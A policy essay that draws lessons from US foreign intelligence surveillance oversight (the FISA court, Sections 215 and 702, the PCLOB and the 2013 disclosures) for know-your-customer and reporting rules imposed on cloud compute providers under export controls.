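# Lessons from secret surveillance oversight for know-your-customer rules in cloud computing

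## The surveillance overseers, the 2013 disclosures and customer checks in the cloud

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities and, in some versions, to report some customers to the government. Governments have begun writing these rules because the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need enormous amounts of computing power, much of which can be rented. Officials would receive the reports mostly out of public view, and the people reported may never find out.

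The United States has decades of experience with such an arrangement. Phone and internet companies hand over customer information for foreign intelligence surveillance under secret orders. A special court, two committees of Congress and, more recently, the small Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) oversee the agencies that receive it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that showed outsiders how that oversight had worked in practice.

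### Computing power for rent

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, in data centers that few organizations can afford to build. These chips are easier to trace than software, which is easily copied, because they are physical objects with owners and addresses. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, therefore called compute an emerging "node for oversight" and proposed that the US government require providers to check their customers. The checks would apply above a compute threshold, adjusted over time so that they fall mainly on developers of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

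Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which owns the data center and often charges by the hour. Customers can log in from anywhere to upload code and data. This leaves a gap in chip export restrictions like those of the United States, because a customer on another continent can use a chip in Virginia without the chip crossing a border. Even without looking at what the customer is computing, the provider knows the name on the account, the means of payment, the number of chips and the hours of use.

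Customer checks come from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to keep records and report large cash transactions so that investigators could trace money from crime and tax evasion. The Patriot Act, a broad security law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, required banks to verify the identity of anyone opening an account. Banks also report suspicious activity to the Treasury Department and are not allowed to tell the customer. The government later cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act as its legal authority for collecting Americans' phone records.

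### Why Congress passed FISA, and whom it put in charge

For much of the twentieth century, presidents ordered national security wiretaps without asking a judge. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated how the agencies had used that freedom. It found that the FBI had wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr., that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and that the NSA and its predecessors had received copies of international telegrams from the companies that carried them for three decades. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice and a critic of current surveillance law, told the Senate that the targets in this period included civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents.

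In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that surveillance for domestic security needed a judge's approval (Donohue, 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*). It did not decide whether surveillance for foreign intelligence did too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set that constitutional question aside and required the government, before wiretapping someone inside the United States, to show a court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

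The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven judges. The Chief Justice of the United States picks them from among sitting federal district judges for staggered seven-year terms, and they continue to hear ordinary cases in their home districts. One of them is on duty in Washington each week. Usually only government lawyers appear, so the proceedings are called *ex parte*, or one-sided.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the surveillance court reviews applications. Justice Department lawyers submit a proposed application, normally a week ahead. The court's staff attorneys review it and write up its weaknesses, and the judge gives a preliminary view. The government then revises the application, asks for a hearing or withdraws. The staff attorneys do not argue the other side, but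 since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or expert who can supply arguments for privacy or explain a technology. A separate three-judge court hears appeals and had issued two decisions by January 2014.

The intelligence committees also grew out of the scandals of the 1970s. The Senate created its committee in 1976 and the House in 1977. By law the executive branch must keep both "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, which in practice the agencies do through classified reports and briefings. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the government reports every violation it identifies under Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications, to the surveillance court and, semiannually, to Congress. The committees can hold hearings, draft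 laws and shape budgets, so their formal powers are far greater than those of a court that can only rule on what comes before it, but they depend heavily on what the agencies have found and written down.

The PCLOB is the youngest of the overseers. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended a similar board in 2004. Congress first placed the board inside the president's office, then made it an independent agency in 2007. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and only the chair works full time.

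The board reviews counterterrorism programs and advises on new laws and policies, considering privacy and civil liberties in both tasks. It can see classified material. For its study of the phone-records program, members read secret court opinions, took briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and watched a demonstration of the program at the NSA. The board can publish its conclusions after officials check the text for secrets, but it cannot order an agency to stop anything. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012. Its first chair as an independent agency took the oath on May 29, 2013, one week before the first Snowden story. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members.

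### What Sections 215 and 702 collected

Section 215 of the Patriot Act expanded a 1998 law on business records. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Donohue writes, it was unclear whether the FBI could obtain records of a truck and a storage locker that the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, had rented. In 1998 Congress therefore let the surveillance court order carriers, hotels, storage companies and vehicle-rental firms to hand over such records. The FBI obtained only one order under that power before 2001. Section 215 then widened it to "any tangible thing" that was relevant to certain terrorism or intelligence investigations.

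On its face, Section 215 was still a way to get particular records for a particular case. But the NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the surveillance court brought that program under Section 215 by accepting a very broad reading of "relevant." Its orders, renewed about every ninety days, required certain phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day and barred them from disclosing the orders. The records showed the numbers on each call, its date and time, and how long it lasted, but not what anyone said.

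The NSA kept the records for five years. Analysts could search them only by starting from a "seed," usually a phone number, after one of 22 designated officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The search then spread in three steps, to the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. In an example from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, where every number has 75 new contacts, one seed gives access to the calling records of 75 numbers at the first step, 75 × 75 = 5,625 at the second, and 75 × 5,625 = 421,875 at the third.

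In the USA Freedom Act of 2015, Congress barred the government from using Section 215 for bulk collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in a later report that this effectively ended the program. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, except for investigations of older matters, and the narrow 1998 law came back into force for the rest. The surveillance court issued three business-records orders in 2025.

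Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers the content of communications such as emails, messages and phone calls. To gather foreign intelligence, the government may target any foreigner it reasonably believes to be abroad, without an individual court order. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court an annual package setting out the categories of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets, searching the results and protecting information about Americans. The judges approve or reject the package but do not approve individual targets, of whom there were 349,823 in 2025, up from 89,138 in 2013.

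Collection takes two forms. In the first, which became famous as PRISM, the government gives an American internet company a "selector," such as an email address, and the company turns over the messages to and from it. In the second, called "upstream" collection, the government has traffic on the internet's main cables scanned for the same selectors.

The argument for Section 702 is that American companies came to carry much of the world's email, including that of foreign targets. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) pointed out that by 2008 many terrorists and other foreign targets were using services based in the United States. Under the 1978 rules, reading a foreigner's email at an American provider could require the same kind of court order as wiretapping someone in the United States. The argument against Section 702 is that Americans' messages to foreigners end up in the same databases.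 According to Goitein, agencies ran more than 13,000 searches of those databases for Americans' information in 2024.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 ended automatically on June 12, 2026, because Congress had not renewed it, but that court approvals already in force remain valid until they expire, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In late November, legislators were still fighting over whether renewal should include a warrant requirement, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

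### June 2013

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* reported that the NSA was collecting millions of Verizon customers' phone records every day, including records of purely domestic calls. Stories about PRISM followed on June 6. Some early accounts overstated how the program worked. PBS's *Obama Defends NSA's Surveillance of Phone, Web and Credit Card Use* described it as tapping into the central servers of nine companies, including Google, Apple and Facebook. According to later descriptions, the companies hand over messages for the selectors they receive. Late on June 6, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, confirmed that PRISM existed and, as MPR News' *Obama defends phone data collection program* (2013) reported, denounced the leaks.

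President Obama answered questions in San Jose the next day, June 7. "Nobody is listening to your telephone calls," he said. He said both programs were "under very strict supervision by all three branches of government," according to the transcript in Daily Kos' *Obama's Reaction to Secret Government Surveillance*. He also said members of Congress had been "consistently informed" and, according to Illinois Public Media's *‘Nobody Is Listening To Your Telephone Calls,’ Obama Says*, had reauthorized the programs repeatedly since 2006.

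Snowden named himself as the source on June 9. On June 12, thirteen senators from both parties asked the PCLOB to investigate and write a public report. Obama met with the board on June 21.

The president had a point. Executive officials ran the programs, the surveillance court had been renewing the phone-records orders for seven years, and Congress had twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 while the collection went on. But these approvals were poor evidence of scrutiny, because outsiders could not tell how closely any branch had examined the programs. The surveillance court did not issue an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the phone-records program until August 29, 2013, more than seven years after first approving it and twelve weeks after the leak. After its review, the PCLOB concluded that the statute gave the program no adequate legal basis.

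### Secrecy and deference

Two complaints about this system, that its overseers are secret and that they are deferential, are easily confused. An overseer is secret when the public and the people it affects cannot learn what it decides or why. An overseer is deferential when it accepts the government's account or judgment without testing it independently. Secrecy and deference often occur together, but neither implies the other.

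The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been unusually secretive. Between 1978 and 2001, by Donohue's count, it issued more than 14,000 orders and one public opinion. But even a secret court can refuse the government. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique because the application did not establish probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or accounts in question. In February it rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, and it approved the plan in April only after the government had tightened the NSA's and CIA's rules on information about Americans. ODNI counts both refusals in its statistics, and the public could read the opinions within months. Two refusals are weak evidence of how the court usually rules.

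Openness, for its part, guarantees very little. In 1944 the Supreme Court heard *Korematsu v. United States* in public, with lawyers on both sides, and published its reasons. It still accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In a more everyday comparison, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted that judges approve wiretap applications in ordinary criminal cases at a higher rate than the surveillance court approves its own. (Approval rates are a crude measure, since the government can rewrite or withdraw a weak request before anyone rules on it.)

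Judges hear only from the government when they sign ordinary search warrants, just as they do in intelligence cases. But the subject of an ordinary search finds out about it and can contest it if a prosecution follows, or sometimes sue. The subject of a FISA order almost never gets that chance. Secrecy therefore removes the later challenge that might have exposed a deferential decision, which makes deference both more harmful and harder to detect.

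The remedies also differ. Publishing a court's opinions doesn't help a judge who has heard only one side, and an amicus with a security clearance can argue the other side without informing the public. Cloud reporting would need some secrecy, because a smuggler who learns of a report can switch providers or names. Designers of a system in which cloud companies report on their customers therefore need to ask which features of surveillance oversight failed and whether their system would share them. The failure may have come from the secrecy, the lack of an opposing advocate, the reliance on the agencies' own account, or something else.

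## What cloud providers must find out and report about their customers

How far cloud reporting would share the weaknesses of surveillance oversight depends first on how much information reaches the government. A KYC rule can require a cloud provider to identify its customers, keep records of what they rent, or report some customers to officials. Policy papers tend to discuss these duties together, but the first two leave the information with the company until an official asks for it, while a reporting duty sends it to the government without a request. Phone companies had their own call records long before 2013, and the dispute that year was over the daily delivery of those records to the NSA.

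The United States has no general rule that imposes all of these duties on cloud companies. A proposal from January 2024 appears to have stalled. An export control in force since November 19, 2026, requires some data centers to examine closely who their customers are.

### What researchers wanted providers to do

In 2023, when Egan and Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, American cloud companies had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim wanted to set their threshold by the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform. Providers can estimate this from the bill. A customer who rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, or about 2.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 989 trillion operations per second at the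 16-bit precision common in training, so the customer has used at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. (Real training runs get well under the maximum.)

The government would write the "high-risk" profiles that providers would use to choose whom to report. Providers would also watch for fraud, and officials could require them to refuse service to particular customers. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run the scheme and design it with the industry. One reason was that a customer could stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers, which would then need to share information.

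They preferred this to a ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which they argued would lose American companies business and push Chinese developers toward other suppliers. Renting out computing power also leaves the provider with some control, since it can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

Egan and Heim argued that the approach requires no trade-off with privacy, because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. This is a good argument about the customer's code and data, but a weaker one about the rental itself. The size and timing of a training run can show a rival how far along a new model is, and a company may accept its supplier knowing this but not want the government to know. The profiles are also a problem, because if the government publishes them, smugglers learn what to avoid, and if it keeps them secret, customers cannot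 tell whether a provider has applied them correctly.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave providers a larger part, with four roles. Providers act as securers by protecting models and data from theft, as record keepers by holding high-level information about who used how much compute, as verifiers by checking customers' identities and some facts about their work, and as enforcers by limiting or cutting off customers who break the rules. The paper treats reporting to the authorities as related to these roles but distinct from them, so a provider could fill all four and send the government nothing until the law required it.

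Other industries already do similar work for governments. Heim and colleagues pointed out that airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. But finding out what a customer is doing with several thousand chips is harder than comparing a face with a passport. From billing and hardware data, a cloud provider can probably tell whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute it has used. It cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To learn that, it would need access to the customer's code and data, or a form of "confidential computing" that lets customers prove specific facts while hiding the rest. Heim and colleagues said the second option needed more research.

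A provider can therefore report only a limited amount from its ordinary business records. To learn more, a government would have to ask providers to inspect their customers' work. That would make cloud reporting more like the collection of content under Section 702 than like the phone-records program.

Both papers also address companies that own their data centers. If Meta trains a model on its own chips, no outside provider can check or report it. Egan and Heim suggested that large companies might monitor and record their internal use as if they were their own customers. Heim and colleagues agreed that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. They also wanted to extend record keeping from foreign customers to American ones that train models at the largest scale. That would bring Americans into the system by design and raise constitutional questions that hardly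 arise for foreign customers abroad.

### The January 2024 proposal

The government's first attempt at know-your-customer rules for cloud providers was aimed at foreign hackers, who can rent American servers under false names, use them against American targets and disappear before investigators arrive. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), where a provider rents out computing capacity and customers run their own software on it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI from October 2023, added a requirement for reports on foreign customers who train powerful models.

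The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024, combined the two orders in one proposal with three main parts.

Under the customer identification program, every American IaaS provider would have had to verify the identities of its foreign customers and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. The provider would have collected customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses they logged in from, and for companies, the names of the real owners. It would have kept these records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used the account. Each year it would have certified to the Commerce Department that its program met the standard, but the identity records would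 mostly have stayed with the provider. The program covered only foreign customers, but a provider can't know which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

The reports on AI training would have gone straight to the government. If a provider knew of a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large model usable for malicious cyber activity, it would have had 15 days to report the transaction, the customer's identity and details of the training run. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models, about 40 times the maximum for the customer with 1,000 chips.

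The special measures went further than either. The Commerce Department could have prohibited accounts or set conditions on them if it found that a foreign person or a whole foreign jurisdiction was a source of malicious cyber activity using American services. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how it should decide when to use this power, and what minimum standards it should set for verification and record keeping.

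In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks as an important step despite their limits. But they urged BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Heim and colleagues similarly worried that developers would move their work to countries with looser oversight. Customers who object to identity checks can also move, but these checks are more familiar and reveal less about a customer's plans.

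President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation did not by itself withdraw BIS's proposed rule, but it removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training, so BIS would need another authority for any new version of them. The identity checks and special measures come from Executive Order 13984, which the revocation did not affect. BIS does not appear to have finalized any part of the proposal, so none of it appears to be binding.

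### The export rule of November 19, 2026

Export controls require a government license to send certain goods to certain places or buyers. In 2009, and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This gap became more awkward as chip controls tightened. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company's office is in another country, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The same company could still rent those chips from a nearby data center.

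The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect at once and BIS will consider comments afterwards. It has an odd origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

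The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It applies to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5, which includes China). An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that directly or indirectly gives such companies a "significant" volume of compute. BIS decides on applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

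The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a large volume to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license at that point. Data centers that served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable.

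All of this depends on what the exporter knows. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so a data center gains nothing by not asking. BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence," including on direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the covered countries. For a customer registered in Singapore, an operator would have to trace the shareholders up to the ultimate parent and find out where it is headquartered. The operator would also have to ask whether the customer is renting on someone else's behalf. This amounts to customer identification, although it serves a license requirement and applies mainly to large volumes.

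BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's speed. To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

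So the rule begins to matter at roughly 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is a lot for a university but little for a leading AI developer, whose data centers hold tens of thousands of such chips. This threshold is also far stricter than the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, although TPP measures how fast the chips can work and the older threshold measured the total work they had done. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second. Chips running continuously at that speed would need a little over four years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

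An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explained that the rule adds up "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked the total is about 12.7 million. How to count several customers is less clear, because BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies." Ten unrelated Chinese firms that rent 100 chips each would together use 15.8 million TPP, though none would come near the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster encouraged companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

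### What the November rule makes companies report

The November rule is an export control, not a general system for cloud providers to report their customers to the government. A French or American company that rents 10,000 chips in Ireland to train a dangerous model would not need to appear in any report under § 744.24. Even a Chinese customer of a data center in Virginia may fall outside the rule, because the license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS describes its targets as "overseas data centers."

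The rule does require reports, but for a different purpose. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if BIS receives certain reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports that the American companies file. Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, which may often be part of the same corporate group as the American company. Neither account describes the reports as lists of a data center's customers.

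Customer names reach the government more directly through license applications. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell the H200 and similar chips to China, and began judging each application separately. In return, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to describe the KYC procedures of the company receiving the chips and to list the intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. BIS expected about 100 additional license applications a year.

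The applicant is usually a chip seller and has to get the list from its buyer, so an American exporter may learn the names of its customer's customers before BIS does. The users on the list aren't applicants and may not know that their names are in an application. This is already cloud reporting on a small scale, and it was introduced through the rules for selling chips, without a separate debate about reporting.

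The export regulations also require companies to keep records, normally for five years, and BIS can demand to see them. A data center may never have to share its due diligence file, but the file may be used in an investigation years after the customer has left.

### Who may see the information

Once information reaches BIS, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs who else may see it. The Act's confidentiality provision, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), covers information that BIS obtains in connection with license applications, record-keeping and reporting requirements, enforcement and other operations under the export law. BIS must withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The provision also exempts the information from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to request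 it as they would other federal records.

Customers benefit from this secrecy too, since it keeps their plans from competitors. But subsection (h) gives them no right to learn that they appear in the files or to correct a mistake. It also does not ban companies from telling customers about a report, although banks face such a ban when they report suspicious transactions.

Federal officials who obtain information relevant to enforcing export controls must pass it to the other agencies with enforcement responsibilities, within limits that protect intelligence and police sources. Agencies without such responsibilities may receive licensing or enforcement information "on a case-by-case basis." That provision of the U.S. Code sets no standard for deciding which cases qualify, and subsection (h) places no general limit on what the receiving agency may do with the information. An agency with different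 interests could therefore find a use for a list of cloud users that a chip seller compiled to get a license.

The chair or ranking minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction over export controls can request any information obtained under the export regulations, including an individual company's report or application, and BIS must provide it. The ranking minority member doesn't need the majority's consent. The committee and its members may not disclose confidential submissions unless the full committee determines that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can also obtain the information but may pass confidential parts only to Congress.

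However, these are rights to ask for information, so a legislator has to know what to request. Congress receives some information without asking. The president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of proposed changes to the regulations and explain the reasons. The Commerce Department must also send Congress an annual report, which 50 U.S.C. 4824 requires to summarize regulatory changes, enforcement actions and approved licenses for "proscribed persons," among other subjects. The statute does not require the report to count the customers whose names companies have submitted, or how often BIS has shared those names with other agencies.

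Courts have a much smaller role. Normally someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the law. The export law, at 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts most export control functions from such review and from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it takes effect. BIS cited the exemption in January 2026 when it changed its China policy immediately and without public comment. In November it invited comments until January 19, 2027, on a rule that companies already had to follow. BIS can also impose license requirements in private letters to individual companies.

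Judges still have some role despite the exemption. BIS must give a company a hearing before imposing a civil penalty. If a company refuses to obey a subpoena, BIS has to go to a federal district court, which can order the company to comply only after notice and a hearing. Courts can probably still hear constitutional claims as well. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that courts will not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress makes that intention clear. But the company is the party to a subpoena dispute or a penalty case, and its customer may never hear of either. No judge approves a report before it reaches BIS, so in that respect cloud customers would have less protection than the targets of a traditional FISA order, although a list of names and chip counts is much less revealing than somebody's email.

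The 2024 proposal rested on the president's emergency powers and belonged to part 7 of the Commerce Department's regulations, outside the export rules in parts 730 to 774. The export law's confidentiality provision and its exemption from judicial review would therefore not have applied automatically. Customers' rights could depend on which statute the agency used for a KYC rule, even if providers had to supply much the same facts under either.

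The table shows who would learn what under the export rules of 2026.

| Who | What they would learn | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Data center operator | Customers' owners, headquarters and ultimate parents, and how much compute they rent | BIS, through inspections and subpoenas; a district court if the operator refuses a subpoena |
| Chip exporter | Whether a data center will serve covered customers above the threshold; for some sales to China, the names of remote users | BIS, with the same powers |
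| BIS | The contents of license applications and required reports, and whatever it obtains in investigations | Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office; courts in penalty, subpoena and constitutional cases |
| Other federal agencies | Information relevant to export enforcement; for agencies without enforcement duties, whatever BIS shares case by case | Their usual overseers; the confidentiality provision adds no separate review |
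| Congressional committees | Advance notice of rule changes and an annual report; individual companies' files on request | Voters, who cannot see the confidential files |
| Cloud customer | What the provider asks for, and perhaps that it has refused service; no right under subsection (h) to learn of a report | The data center operator |
| Public | Published rules, and information the Secretary of Commerce releases in the national interest | No one |

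## Legal interpretations the public cannot read

Anyone can read the export rules that now apply to data centers, but that helps only if officials interpret them roughly as everyone else does. In surveillance law, judges and officials sometimes interpreted public laws in ways that few outsiders would have guessed, and then classified those interpretations.

Critics use the term "secret law" for a binding legal interpretation or order that the people it affects cannot read. It differs from a secret fact, such as the name of a target. When the FBI taps a suspected spy's phone, the suspect doesn't know about the tap, but anyone can read the statute that sets the conditions for one. If a court decides in secret that the same statute also covers the suspect's neighbors, they cannot find that out by reading it. Unlike a secret fact, which usually matters to one case, an interpretation carries over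 to later cases.

A ruling can also be secret from only some people. A phone company can read the order it receives, but its customers can't.

### How every phone record became relevant

Congress added the word "relevant" to Section 215 in March 2006, partly to limit the provision. The government now had to show "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records it wanted were relevant to an authorized investigation. A "threat assessment," the FBI's preliminary look at a possible danger, did not count as an authorized investigation. Orders could cover only things that a grand jury or a court could demand by subpoena. Someone reading the law in 2006 might have thought it covered requests for a particular suspect's records, such as a hotel bill.

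On May 24, 2006, the surveillance court relied on the same words to approve the bulk collection of phone records. The court stated in its order that the records were relevant but did not explain why. The argument was in the government's application, which drew on a secret 2004 ruling that had let the NSA collect internet records in bulk under another part of FISA. The government argued, roughly, that the calls of unknown terrorists were somewhere among everyone's calls, and that analysts could not tell in advance which records would connect a known terrorist to an unknown one. Because analysts could trace those connections only if they had the whole set, the government argued, the whole set was relevant, even though nearly every record in it concerned people who had nothing to do with terrorism.

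Judge Claire Eagan accepted this reasoning in August 2013, when the court first explained why it approved the orders. She also noted that no phone company had ever challenged one. The companies had little reason to, since the law protected them from lawsuits if they obeyed in good faith, and the records were about other people.

People who objected to the surveillance had trouble getting courts to hear their challenges. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to collect their messages. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was able to challenge the phone records program because it was a Verizon customer and Snowden had leaked the order requiring Verizon to hand over call records. A district judge in New York still ruled for the government. In May 2015, the Second Circuit, the federal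 appeals court there, reversed that decision in *ACLU v. Clapper* and held that Section 215 had never authorized the program.

The government had compared its orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can also bring in many useless records. The Second Circuit answered that even very broad subpoenas concern particular people or companies over a particular period, whereas the phone orders covered everyone and had no natural end. The government also could not name the investigation to which all these records were relevant. It relied on counterterrorism in general, which made the words "authorized investigation" pointless. The statute's exclusion of threat assessments would also make little sense if the government could collect everyone's records before it suspected anyone. The court warned that the same logic would let the government build similar collections of financial and medical records.

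The government also argued that Congress had approved its interpretation of Section 215 by renewing the provision in 2010 and 2011. Courts often assume that legislators who reenact a law accept how judges have interpreted it. The Second Circuit refused to assume this, because the public and many members of Congress had not known about the interpretation.

The Second Circuit did not order an immediate stop to bulk collection, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating a replacement. The USA Freedom Act then allowed a six-month wind-down, and the surveillance court let collection continue for that period, writing that it disagreed with the Second Circuit. The government's reading was not absurd, since judges still split over it once it was argued in public, but secrecy had delayed that disagreement for seven years.

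In *Clapper*, the ACLU sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Second Circuit found that FISA did not bar the suit. But the export law rules out most such suits, so a cloud customer who discovered an equally strained reading of the export rules might have only a constitutional claim left. The Second Circuit decided *Clapper* without ruling on the constitutional questions.

### The data center that did not count as a communications provider

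A more recent dispute reportedly concerned a data center. To collect messages under Section 702, the government sends a directive to an "electronic communication service provider." Before 2024, the definition of that term covered phone carriers, services such as email, companies that offer the public remote storage or processing, and, as a catch-all, "any other communication service provider who has access to wire or electronic communications."

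In 2022 a company that had received a directive asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to exclude some of its services. The court agreed in its *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022), which the government published. The judge looked at each service separately, because a company can be a communications provider when it runs email but not when it does other work. The government argued that the disputed services gave people the ability to send and receive messages. The judge disagreed and cited earlier decisions about cell phones, which people use to reach a communication service but which do not provide one themselves. The judge also found that the catch-all part of the provider definition did not apply.

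The three-judge appeals court agreed in 2023, so the government lost a case argued by two opposing sides, which the surveillance court rarely hears. The government released both opinions on August 23 of that year "to the greatest extent practicable," according to ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023). But redactions hide the company's name and nearly everything about its services. In the key sentence of the 2022 opinion, the judge concludes that "in providing" [redacted], [redacted] is not a provider of electronic communication service. Another company could learn the legal test from the opinions, but not what kind of business the courts had found to fall outside the definition.

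*The New York Times* reported in April 2024 that the dispute was about a data center for cloud computing, as Goitein told the Senate. The exact type of service is still classified, though The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that it is widely believed to be individual cloud data centers. The opinion also shows that the government did not rely on the part of the definition that covers remote storage and processing for the public, which seems to describe ordinary cloud companies. The disputed service may therefore have been something less familiar, such as housing servers that other companies operate, but this is a guess because the redactions leave the public with little evidence.

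The government then asked Congress to change the definition. Goitein said the drafters deliberately used vague and broad language to conceal the type of provider, because it was classified. The text that the House Rules Committee posted in April 2024 added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. The new wording omitted "communication" before "service provider" and made access to equipment enough. Nearly every business provides some service and has access to a phone or a computer. Congress exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities such as libraries, but Goitein reads the definition as still covering grocery stores, barber shops and the landlords of office buildings.

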